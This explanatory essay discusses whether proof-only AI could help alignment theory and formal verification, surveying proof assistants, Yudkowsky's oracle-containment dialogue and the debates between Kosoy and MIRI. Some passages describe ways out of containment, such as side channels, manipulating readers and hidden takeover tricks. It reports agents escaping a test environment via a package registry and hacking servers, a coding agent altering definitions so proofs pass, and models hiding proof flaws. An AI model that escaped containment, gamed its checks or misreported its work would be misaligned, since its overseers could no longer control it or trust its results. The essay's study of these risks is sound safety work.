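# Mathematics-only AI for alignment theory and formal verification

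## Proof-only systems and the three jobs proposed for them

A proof-only system is an AI trained only on formal mathematics, whose only output is formal statements and proofs. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make advanced AI pursue what its designers intend. Researchers in that field have the least reason to trust the AI systems most able to help them. A system trained on logic and algebra, but on no text about people, computers or money, seems to avoid this problem. It might prove theorems far better than any human and still be harmless, and people could then use its theorems to make more capable AI safe.

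Supporters propose three jobs for a mathematics-only AI: advancing the theory of agents and alignment, proving properties of trained neural networks, and producing verified code for critical software. All three rely on the proof assistant, a kind of program that has existed for about forty years.

### What a computer checks when it checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal statement, by contrast, is a claim written in a logical language with every term defined, so that a machine can check a proof of it. People and AI systems write such statements and proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The example below, adapted from the official Lean tutorial, proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

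```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨i, hi⟩, ⟨j, hj⟩ =>
    ⟨i + j, by rw [hi, hj, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there exists (∃) some k such that n is 2 times k. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The name `IsEven` has no meaning of its own, so `IsBlue` would work just as well.

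The theorem starts on the next line with its name and two arbitrary numbers, a and b. The line after that lists two assumptions, `ha` (a is even) and `hb` (b is even). The conclusion, that a + b is even, comes after them. These lines and the definition make up the formal statement, and everything after the last `:=` is the proof.

By the definition, an assumption that a is even consists of some number i and the fact that a = 2 * i. The `match` line unpacks both assumptions, and the line below it names their parts: i with its fact `hi`, and j with its fact `hj`. The last line has to give a number whose double is a + b. It gives i + j, which leaves the equation a + b = 2 * (i + j) to prove. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", proves this by substitution. It replaces a with 2 * i and b with 2 * j, then uses a library fact, `Nat.mul_add`, to multiply out the bracket. Both sides are now the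 same expression, which completes the proof. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers because it doesn't depend on any particular pair.

Most of the software involved in checking this file doesn't have to be trusted. `rw` is a small program that searches for the right substitutions. It may have bugs, but it has to produce a complete proof in a much simpler core language, and only the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels, explains that the central step is to work out which statement the submitted proof proves and compare it with the one claimed. Kernels can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for controlling AI by mathematical proof, cites a checker for the Metamath system that takes 300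 lines of Python. Lean's kernel is bigger, and programmers occasionally find errors in it, but outsiders can write independent versions and compare the results.

### Finding a proof and recognising one

A formal proof is a string of symbols. In a language with 50 symbols there are 50ⁿ strings of length n, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, while the time to check each one in Metamath grows only linearly. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that formal verification is a search problem, like finding a good move in Go, and that AI has handled such problems well. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, argues in the magazine Asterisk that formal mathematics also suits AI training because a checker can grade every attempt automatically. Most writing has no automatic test of whether the reasoning is right, so training depends on human judges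 or imitations of them.

Kang and Kim (2026) make the asymmetry exact in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Write Prf(p, σ) for "p is a proof of the statement σ". For any given p and σ, a finite computation can check whether this holds. "σ has a proof" means ∃p Prf(p, σ), which a single example establishes. "σ has no proof" means ∀p ¬Prf(p, σ), which covers infinitely many candidates, so no finite list of failures can establish it.

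Kang and Kim prove that no AI, however clever, would change this. Their result covers any system that tries some computable number of candidate proofs for each statement, answers "yes" if one passes, and otherwise answers "no". Every "yes" is correct, but the "no" is wrong for infinitely many statements that have proofs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, someone could list those exceptions in a table and check the table first. That procedure would correctly sort all statements into provable and unprovable, and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

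If a prover settles most problems of some kind within an hour but has been stuck on one for a month, a mathematician may reasonably begin to suspect that the statement is false, but can't be certain. The natural next step is to have the prover search for a proof of the negation, which would be as conclusive as a proof of the original statement. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, so both searches can run forever.

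Proof checking is attractive for safety because it doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so a mathematician can accept a theorem from an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that it works whether or not the AI that found the proof is aligned. The Lean reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like proofs from a possibly malicious author. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

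### Ignorance, confinement and neither

People debating mathematical AI and safety conflate three kinds of system, and they often treat a reassurance about one kind as if it applied to another.

The case for a proof-only system is that, if trained only on mathematics, it would lack the information to plan against its operators, whatever goals it acquired in training. Nothing in the axioms of mathematics implies that there are humans, data centres or an off switch. Sceptics answer that the system still runs on a physical computer, and that nobody knows how to secure one against a superhuman intelligence. The argument also requires training data free of information about the world. That rules out ordinary text and arguably even human-written Lean files, where comments and variable names carry traces of the people who wrote them. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained on such restricted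 data could become strong at mathematics at all.

Developers train an output-restricted model on everything, but let it output only formal proofs that pass a checker. The safety argument is that this channel is narrow. In the strictest version, people choose the theorem in advance, the model writes a proof, the checker prints 1 or 0, and nobody reads the proof. A hostile system could do very little through that channel. It could do more if people read its proofs, and still more if it could suggest which theorems to prove, because it would then influence the direction of research. Unfortunately, theorists would want those two features most.

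The channel argument also assumes that nothing except the proof can leave the system. In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment. According to Kang and Kim, the agents escaped through the registry that supplied the environment's software packages, the only part with some connection to the internet. Roughly 700 agents then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were not writing proofs, but a kernel checking their output would not have stopped them from escaping through the registry.

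A general model that is good at mathematics has neither protection. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, which it had given roughly four thousand problems. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. *ProofStudio* (2026), which describes a browser interface for five proof assistants, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. A kernel rejects a formal proof that contains such an error, but in a prose proof a careful reader has to find it. Even a perfect record of formal proofs would be evidence only that the theorems are correct, not that the model behaves safely when someone connects it to email or a bank account. The case for its safety has to rest on its training or on monitoring.

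Plenty of current work combines a general model with strict checking. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the threat model allows for any agent being wrong or gaming its objective. Trust in the programs depends on a listed set of kernels, compilers and parsers, and on human review of the specifications, which state formally what each program must do. This protects people who use the finished program but does not contain the agents, and it should not count as evidence that the agents are safe to run.

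Successes by general models are also poor evidence about proof-only systems. They show that a machine can do the mathematics after learning from nearly everything people have written.

### Three jobs for one prover

A single system could serve partly philosophical theory, neural networks and operating systems because, as the Lean tutorial explains, there is no sharp line in practice between verifying a theorem and verifying a machine. Once somebody has described the machine in mathematical terms, a claim about it is also a theorem.

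In alignment theory, the prover might receive a formal definition of a learning agent and a class of environments, and prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses while it is still learning.

A proof-only system might prove that a trained network steering a vehicle never commands more than a certain turning angle for any sensor reading within a stated range. This is a mathematical question because a trained network is a fixed, though very large, formula. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research funder ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) argued that testing would be too unreliable for certifying powerful AI, because such systems can find and exploit situations beyond human experience. By then, researchers had already applied formal methods to some AI systems with more than 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

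Verifying code is the most established of the three jobs. Marblestone cites Amazon Web Services, which uses Lean to prove that access-control policies in Cedar, its permissions system, have key safety and security properties.

Proofs about networks and code usually aim to show that some bad event can never happen, on any input, at any time. No number of passed tests can show this, but Kang and Kim describe how a finite proof can. The prover looks for an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, is preserved by every step, and rules out the bad event. Checking these conditions requires examining the starting states and individual steps, but not whole runs. By induction, the guarantee then holds for runs of any length.

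A failed search has worse consequences in these two jobs than in pure mathematics, where the loss is computing time. If a prover fails to prove a program safe, the program may be unsafe, or it may be safe for a reason the prover has not found, and its owners may well be running it already.

### Reading the statement

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over a hundred pages long, but the statement fits on one line: for natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n > 2 and xyz ≠ 0, then xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out this difference because, if a kernel checks the proof, a person only has to read the statement. This is the main reason to think that people could supervise a mathematician much better than they are.

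They do have to read it closely. Without the condition xyz ≠ 0, the claim is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. With a condition that no number can meet, such as n > 2 and n < 2, it is true but worthless. If the definition in the Lean example above had 3 in place of 2, `IsEven` would mean "multiple of three", but the kernel would still accept the same proof and the theorem would still be called `sum_of_evens`. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) states that a successful check establishes only the encoded proposition, relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms.

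Many such errors arise during translation from prose into formal statements. People needed more than a decade to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and finished in 2014. Autoformalization uses AI to do this work. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed training one model to translate prose into formal code and another to translate the code back into English, then checking that the result reproduces the original. Language models can now translate prose into formal code, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that formalising two results from 2026 took hours to days. The same survey describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, the problem sets that researchers use to test provers. Some of the statements were true only because nothing could satisfy their conditions. A proof-only system cannot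 read prose, so either people or a general model must write its formal statements. If a general model writes them, somebody has to check the work of a system that has all the world knowledge the proof-only design was meant to avoid.

The amount there is to read varies greatly between the three jobs. Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state because everyone already agrees on what numbers and powers are. A theorem that an agent is "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, is only as good as the definition of that word, and no agreed definition exists. With networks and code, there can also be a gap between the mathematical description and the real device. Kang and Kim observe that a theorem about a mathematical function has no such gap, because nobody deploys the function. They argue that if OpenAI's test environment had had a safety proof, the proof could have been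 valid for a model in which the registry only fetched packages, and the agents would still have escaped.

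## The view that alignment theory lacks definitions, not proofs

A prover needs somebody to give it a statement to prove. Several people who have spent years on alignment theory think the field has so few statements worth proving that even a perfect prover would go unused most of the time. They come mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that hired mathematicians to work on alignment in the 2010s. The best-known version of their case is *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the wiki Arbital and left partly in note form.

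### How the oracle shrinks to one bit

Alice first proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that "do nothing except answer questions" is itself a goal that someone has to build into the system, and that it is hard to formalise. He adds that an AI that acts in the world with its own technology, which he calls a genie, could protect people from other dangerous AIs. An oracle can't do that unless someone asks it how to build a genie, and then the oracle is no easier to make safe than a genie. So the restriction is worth having only if it makes the AI much safer.

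Alice moves the oracle to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the transistors, and that a much smarter mind might find a use for this. Alice then runs the AI inside three nested simulations and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate the person who reads its answers, so Alice decides not to tell it about humans. Bob thinks it might deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice limits each answer to a few bits and fixes its timing, because the moment an answer arrives also carries information.

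A few bits can't encode a design, so Bob asks Alice what she would do with them. She would ask the oracle which of two policies offers the better way out of the danger from AI. But nobody could check the answer, and a hostile oracle could pick the policy that favours a later hostile AI. Alice doubts that the oracle could coordinate with a system that doesn't exist yet. Bob says there is proof that it could, presumably meaning theorems in which programs that know each other's code cooperate without communicating.

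Alice's final design excludes every question whose answer people can't check. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that the design might work but says it is now useless.

Yudkowsky's *Safe but useless* (2016), a companion entry, compares the design to scissors wrapped in foam rubber, which can no longer hurt anyone or cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that is no defence until someone names a very useful thing to do by cutting clay. Yudkowsky accepts that people could very likely trust a "yes" from the box, but objects that nobody knows how to save the world by sometimes learning for certain that a theorem is provable.

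Alice protests that the box could settle the Riemann hypothesis and carry mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob replies that the box helps only researchers who know exactly which theorem they want but don't know whether it follows from the axioms. He says MIRI had basically never been in that position for more than about seven days at a time, because most of the work was thinking up the theorems. If MIRI had owned the box from the start, he argues, certain fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's field would be ahead by only a week or a month.

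That figure is an insider's recollection of one institute, and it may understate how much the box would have helped. Researchers without a strong prover have little reason to write down conjectures they could never settle by hand, so any institute without the box would probably have some shortage of precise conjectures.

A commenter on Arbital noted that the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables makes a logical formula true. The equivalence holds for proofs up to a fixed length. Engineers already use SAT solvers to check chip designs, so "useless" is too strong. One bit per question is also a looser limit than it looks, because a user can ask whether there is a solution in which the first variable is true, fix that variable according to the answer, and move on to the next. A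 thousand questions produce a complete solution with a thousand variables, which could encode a small program or a circuit. This gives a hostile AI some influence again, because it can steer which solution comes out by declining to answer. Someone also still has to write the formula that specifies what the program must do.

Alice finally suggests that the AI could propose theorems itself, for example by showing the form of a "tiling agent", an agent that can safely build successors that reason as it does. Bob worries that the AI would hide a trick in its proposals that lets it take over.

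### Looking for a theorem that would help

Yudkowsky doubts the usefulness of a theorem prover more than its safety. In a September 2021 debate with him about how hard alignment is, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought this plausible. He pictured a "shallow mind" that learns vast numbers of proof patterns through self-play and searches very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. In his view, if aliens promised an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, then building such a mind might be a way to survive. He said that such a plan would trump every other line of research.

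Yudkowsky saw a "huge visible distance" between producing machine-readable proofs and solving alignment. Ngo had been thinking of alignment as an especially hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world and, on many interpretations, plan experiments to distinguish them, and that people have to understand and judge its answers. A proof-only system requires none of this, so it might be safe, but he expected little from it for the same reason.

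In a follow-up thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, one reader tried to supply the missing theorem. It had roughly this form:

```
∃ f : (A → R) → A  such that  P(f)
```

A is the set of available actions, and a function from A to the real numbers R gives each action a score. The optimiser f takes such a function and returns an action. P is a safety property, such as f never creating other optimisers that make it fail at its original objective. The reader hoped that a proof would provide both f and the guarantee that it satisfies P. This relates to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on.

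Yudkowsky answered that if humans could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be much closer to survival than they are. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, considered some candidates for P. If P requires f to choose the action with the highest score, then f exists, at least when the list of actions is finite, because one could go through the list and take the best. Mathematicians call this function argmax, and proving that it exists doesn't help, because the list is far too long to go through. If P instead requires a reasonably good score within a fixed amount of computation, f would be worth having, but Soares expected somebody to end the world before a prover found it.

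Even then, the guarantee would apply only once someone supplied a correct function from actions to scores. Writing that function requires a description of the world coarse enough to compute with, a way to work out what each action leads to, and a way to judge the result. Soares thought that anyone who had all three would have solved alignment already and could probably describe how to build the system directly, without a prover. Another reply in the thread was about how to state that an AI puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. According to that reply, anyone who can state this has done "250% of the work".

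Soares's argument depends on the definitions being the hard part of alignment. The same argument would be wrong for most of mathematics. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was a tiny part of the work compared with proving it.

The reader reasonably replied that nobody at the time knew how to build an AI that reliably pursued even a bad goal, such as maximising paperclips. A proven f would almost certainly destroy the world while producing the strawberries, but it would still be progress on one part of alignment. Soares's argument doesn't rule this out, and he said he wasn't claiming that no useful sentence exists. But P refers to optimisers, so stating it requires a definition of one, and the reader admitted to not really understanding what optimisation is.

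### Questions that nobody can hand out

A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread, recalled that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI used to tell people that alignment looks like a programming problem but is more of a mathematics problem. The thread began with a mathematician's report that colleagues were asking what to do with themselves now that AI could prove career-defining theorems on request. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, replied that alignment may look like a mathematics problem but is more of a philosophical and conceptual one. Benson-Tilsen didn't think anyone could feasibly direct mathematicians new to the field toward the parts that matter. Those parts require people who will work on an unresolved question for years while keeping their main ideas provisional, and few seem inclined to do that. Benson-Tilsen allowed that this might be a delusion.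 A prover that can't read prose would be even harder to direct toward such questions.

In another online exchange, Benson-Tilsen had asked how anyone would get world-saving work out of a superhuman proof assistant. He guessed that any answer would involve people understanding the proofs as well as receiving a yes or no, which would need a much wider channel than the one Bob accepted.

One forum commenter argued that the core difficulty of alignment is producing definitions and theorem statements, which a proof assistant can't help with. Another granted that a harmless superhuman prover is probably possible, but saw no way to state the alignment problem in a form it could accept.

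One example, from a reply in the 2026 thread, is counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. They come up quickly in theories of agents. Suppose a deterministic program is going to turn left. To compare its options, it has to evaluate what would happen if it turned right. Since the code determines what the program does, "this program turns right" is as false as 2 + 2 = 5. In standard logic, a false statement implies everything, so a prover could show both that turning right leads to disaster and that it leads to paradise, and a kernel would accept both proofs. The theory lacks a better definition of "if", and according to the reply, even listing the properties such a definition should have requires philosophical progress.

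According to the same reply, some other problems are defined well enough but too hard, because they require proofs about programs, which are complicated and varied. A working mathematician agreed in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that many of the problems are either ill-defined or too hard. So even these sceptics don't attribute every difficulty to poor definitions, and the hard but well-defined problems are a reason to want a stronger prover.

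Mathematicians make a similar complaint about their own subject. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis writes that the profession awards its best jobs for hard theorems and "zero points" for definitions, although everyone in it knows that much of the hard work happens outside proving. If Bessis is right, the number of theorems AI has proved is a poor guide to how much it could help a young field that lacks basic concepts.

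### Too few statements, or too little time

The case against the prover contains two claims that need separate support. The formulation claim is that alignment theory progresses slowly because researchers can't state what they want to prove. The pace claim is that moderately faster progress in the theory wouldn't change how advanced AI turns out.

For the formulation claim, let p be the share of research time spent proving statements that are already written down. A perfect prover would cut this time to zero, so theoretical research would go 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If MIRI's mathematical work had taken four years and the prover had saved one month, p would be about 0.02 and the speed-up about 2 percent. If p were one half, the speed would double.

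The formulation claim requires more than a small p. The time spent on definitions also has to stay the same when proofs take almost no time. Mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong when it implies something absurd, or when they can't prove a result that ought to follow from it. A fast prover might bring those discoveries forward by months. How often this would happen has to be tested, and provers strong enough for that are recent. The claim also requires that the pieces people have formalised, such as Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning agents, make up a small or unimportant part of the problem.

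The pace claim appears in the dialogue when Bob dismisses general progress in mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool. Yudkowsky's standard is what he calls a pivotal act, a step that by itself gets the world out of immediate danger. Suppose that the remaining theory would take T years at the old pace, that dangerous AI arrives in D years, and that a prover makes theory s times as fast. The prover changes the outcome only if

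```
D < T ≤ s × D
```

With five years left, a 2 percent speed-up makes the difference only if T falls between 5 and 5.1 years, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If theory became three times as fast, any T up to 15 years would do. Benson-Tilsen guessed, very roughly, that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to a solution. On that estimate, more than forty years of work remain at the old pace, so theory would have to move more than eight times as fast to finish in five years.

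This calculation treats theory as worthless until it is finished. If developers can use half a theory to spot a bad design or decide when to stop, every speed-up has some value and there is no single deadline to meet. The date D isn't fixed either. Benson-Tilsen would rather see people work on raising human intelligence, and another participant in the 2026 thread wanted to combine that with a halt to research on general AI. A halt would make D larger and widen the range of T for which a prover determines whether the theory is finished in time, so people who favour a long pause have more reason to want a prover.

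Someone could reject the formulation claim and still hold the pace claim, believing that provers will double the speed of theory and that this won't be nearly enough. Someone else could think that definitions are the slow step and that a modest speed-up would be valuable, so it would make sense to support people who are good at writing definitions. The pace claim counts equally against human work on the same theory. According to the participant who recalled MIRI's old slogan, MIRI itself mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time.

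## The view that a strong prover would speed up alignment theory

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had matched a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading school mathematics contest (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). One of them, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda aims to state alignment as theorems about what learning agents will achieve, took the result as a reason to think that work on AI provers could reduce the risk from AI. She argued that good enough provers would greatly speed up agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that seeks basic definitions and theorems about agents, and might even determine whether it succeeds.

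### Proofs as a step in the loop

Kosoy accepts much of what the sceptics say. She wrote that a lot of agent foundations is searching for the right formalizations, not just solving formally stated problems. But she called obtaining proofs "a critical arc in the loop" of proposing a definition, seeing what follows and revising it.

Suppose a theorist defines a learning agent and conjectures that in any environment it will eventually earn nearly as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start. The conjecture is false because in some environments one wrong move at the beginning destroys all chance of reward, and an agent that is still learning can't tell which move that is. The theorist might spend weeks on a proof before seeing this, while a strong prover might disprove the conjecture in minutes. The theorist would still have to decide whether to exclude such environments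 or give the agent an adviser, but could do so sooner. The theorist would also have to read the disproof to learn why the conjecture fails, so the single bit from Yudkowsky's provability oracle would not be enough.

The other half of Kosoy's case is that a prover would direct progress in AI toward alignment in a relatively safe way, so its benefit would grow as AI in general became more dangerous. In a similar discussion, another forum participant hoped for AI that becomes superhuman at proofs while staying bad at manipulating people, but didn't expect this to work at arbitrarily high levels of capability.

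Kosoy also said that the benefit stops growing once provers are so good that only other kinds of work limit the theory's progress. Yudkowsky thought proving had never been what held MIRI back, so the two disagree about how much proving is left to speed up.

She also limited her endorsement to a hypothetical project whose members would build a prover for agent foundations, use it for nothing else and let no dangerous knowledge leak. They would publish their techniques very selectively or not at all, keep the code closed, and perhaps offer the prover as a service to selected people. She said she was not claiming that prover research at Google DeepMind was good on balance, and that she didn't consider its parent company, Alphabet, a responsible actor.

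### The question bank

In late December 2024, an undergraduate made a similar case in a forum post called *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*. The student expected models to write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months, because OpenAI's o3 model had just made a large jump on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Lean gives a clean training signal. The student argued that alignment theorists had two to three months to prepare for a period when they could consult the equivalent of star PhD students on demand, while AI was still fairly poor at planning long projects.

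The student asked theorists to agree on formal definitions in every field that theoretical alignment touches, but not to spend time formalising proofs of known theorems. The student also wanted each researcher to write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that people wouldn't waste the first week or two after a strong prover came out deciding what to ask it. The student wanted only formal proofs, because most models of the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they couldn't complete.

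Trying to fill such a bank is an easy way to test the claim that the field has few statements to prove. The student tried, and reported after a few weeks of learning Lean that no bank existed because there was no language for asking the questions. Lean's users had not formalised most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (outcomes of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). Adding them soon became too large a project for one person, and the winter break ended.

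These are textbook notions with agreed definitions, so a gap in a software library stopped the student, which is a much smaller problem than having no definition of corrigibility. People had also put alignment results into Lean before. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) describes doing so for a theorem about debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue before a judge. Irving called the theorem fairly simple.

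The forecast was too early. One commenter had doubted at the time that the period would last only two to three months, and could imagine it lasting several years. In July 2025 a general Google model reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, but it wrote its proofs in prose. By January 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reported solving all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard undergraduate contest, in Lean. It used a general coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In August, Willison (2026) relayed OpenAI's announcement that a general model had solved ten problems, for under $2,000 each, on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

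In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements, and used the graph to choose what to prove next. One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions.

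This undermines the student's window more than the late date does. The forecast was of a brilliant prover that couldn't plan, and its ignorance was supposed to make it safe. But the strong provers that arrived were general models, and with the right tools they completed an eleven-day project largely on their own.

The library gap is closing quickly. *AutoformBot* (2026) describes how thousands of AI agents turned 26 open textbooks, on subjects including probability and combinatorics, into more than 45,000 Lean declarations. *From Agents to Axioms* presents a machine-written library of 412 theorems and lemmas in statistical learning theory, a subject close to Kosoy's.

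The bank itself has made less progress. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, a mathematician offered to formalise work by Kosoy, MIRI and others for between $7,000 and $30,000. A person would write every definition, theorem and conjecture, and AI would write most of the proofs. The mathematician had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, so each file would include small sanity-check lemmas, and a tool would confirm that the finished proof matched the human-written statement. Researchers could later apply large amounts of computing power to the conjectures, or offer bounties for them. The mathematician conceded that the field currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. The proposal had drawn no bids, although one small unfunded application is weak evidence about the field.

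Researchers who already use AI this way provide better evidence for Kosoy's loop. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) report that AI tools can now write rigorous proofs in the theory of machine learning from a high-level sketch. For one paper, they say, the AI also turned informal intuitions into precise definitions, imperfectly but well enough for a first draft. They already knew the outline of the proofs, so AI mainly saved them time on the details. The AI could interpret their phrases because its training had covered the standard meanings, which a proof-only system's training would not include.

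### Searching for definitions by machine

If good definitions are scarce, a prover might help look for them. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, another forum proposal, begins with a model that learns by trying to prove or disprove random strings of logical symbols. People type in definitions but no proofs. To add the gradient, for example, they define it in terms of limits, limits in terms of inequalities, and so on down to set theory. They then define computer programs and how they run, so that the model can work on questions like "will program X do Y?"

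Next they choose a toy problem and search for short programs that solve it and have many short, provable theorems about them. Most of the early results would be trivial, so the search ignores theorems that can be proved in a few lines or that hold for programs that do nothing. It could also ignore any theorem that a version of the model with a tenth of the parameters can prove. People would read the remaining designs and theorems, hoping to learn something about AI. The proposal strongly warns against giving the programs large amounts of computing power, or even keeping software that could run them.

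A related forum proposal states the hope behind this view as the Simple Alignment Solution Assumption, which holds that problems such as corrigibility have short mathematical solutions, that theorems determine these solutions almost uniquely, and that experts could recognise one within a few days. The solutions would resemble ideas like expected utility and logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. If the assumption is right, a machine could search for simple structures with many short, useful theorems about them.

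The proposal counts a theorem as useful if it often helps to prove or disprove random statements. The test adds the theorem to the assumptions and measures how often the prover uses it. The associative law would score well, but so would 1 = 2, because everything follows from it. The test therefore only makes sense for theorems that already have a proof.

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, give a more careful version. Let T be the theorems already known, and let R(T) be the statements that a prover can derive from T in at most k steps. A new theorem t is useful if

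```
R(T ∪ {t})  contains many more statements than  R(T)
```

and t is short. Without the second condition, one could join a hundred theorems with "and" and count the result as one very useful theorem. The same idea suits definitions even better. A definition is an abbreviation, so it makes nothing provable that wasn't provable before, and shorter statements and proofs are all it can contribute inside a formal system.

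In practice the test depends heavily on the prover. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving* (2015) tested two automatic provers on random theorems in propositional logic, with other random theorems added as axioms. The proofs they found tended to get longer. An extra axiom can't lengthen the shortest proof, since the old one still works, but it can give the search more ways to go wrong. A good theorem might therefore fail the test because a particular prover handles it badly.

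The test is also a poor guide to what mathematicians value. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library, people single out by listing them as main results, putting them on curated lists or naming them. He paired each of these theorems with one from the same subfield that people had not singled out. A score based on how later proofs use a theorem identified the singled-out one in 58 to 63 percent of pairs, against 50 percent for guessing. Features known once a theorem is proved, such as its length and what its proof draws on, identified it in 78 to 83 percent, and adding later use made no measurable difference.

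*Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes a different score, which favours short statements whose proofs stay long even after compression. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very highly. In Gangloff's data, a simple ratio of proof length to statement length identified the right theorem in 67 to 69 percent of pairs. A better score is still possible, and what mathematicians admire may not be what alignment needs. Gangloff also studied only theorems, not definitions, and writes that models don't yet explore mathematics by inventing fruitful new premises.

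Even a perfect measure of mathematical usefulness wouldn't identify the concepts that matter for alignment. A definition of corrigibility matters because people may want to switch a machine off, and nothing about random logical statements makes that property more useful than thousands of others. The forum proposal says that humans would add further requirements, but those would have to specify what makes a design safe, which is much of what the search was meant to find. Simplicity doesn't separate safe designs from dangerous ones either. The proposal's example is AIXI-tl, a formal design for a general agent that is short to describe, impractically slow, and unsafe. If equally simple but faster designs exist, the search would probably find those too.

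### Whether the methods stay in the prover

The main objection to Kosoy's plan, raised by one participant in reply to her, is that provers would speed up general AI, mostly through the research behind them. The participant argued that the techniques would spread to general models, improve their reasoning and bring dangerous AI closer.

How much this matters depends on how much the prover helps. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in D years without the prover project and in D′ years with it, and that a prover, available from the start, makes theory s times as fast. More theory gets done by the deadline only if

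```
s × D′ > D
```

If D, the time left before dangerous AI, is five years and the prover speeds up theory by 2 percent, as Yudkowsky's recollection of MIRI suggests, then bringing dangerous AI forward by more than about five weeks would make the project harmful. If the prover doubles the speed of theory, the project is worthwhile unless it halves the time left. People who doubt that provers help therefore have reason to worry about even a small effect on general AI.

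Kosoy had written in her original post that discovering theorems was not the main driver of progress in AI. She thought it would be great news if it became one, because people would finally understand something about what they were building. Replying to the participant, she granted that some techniques might transfer, but pointed out that there is no easy way to generate large amounts of labelled data outside mathematics. She added that a responsible project could keep its methods secret. The participant answered that general models might one day grade each other's reasoning steps, and that prover research might need so much computing power that only a large company could do it, in which case the ideas would probably spread.

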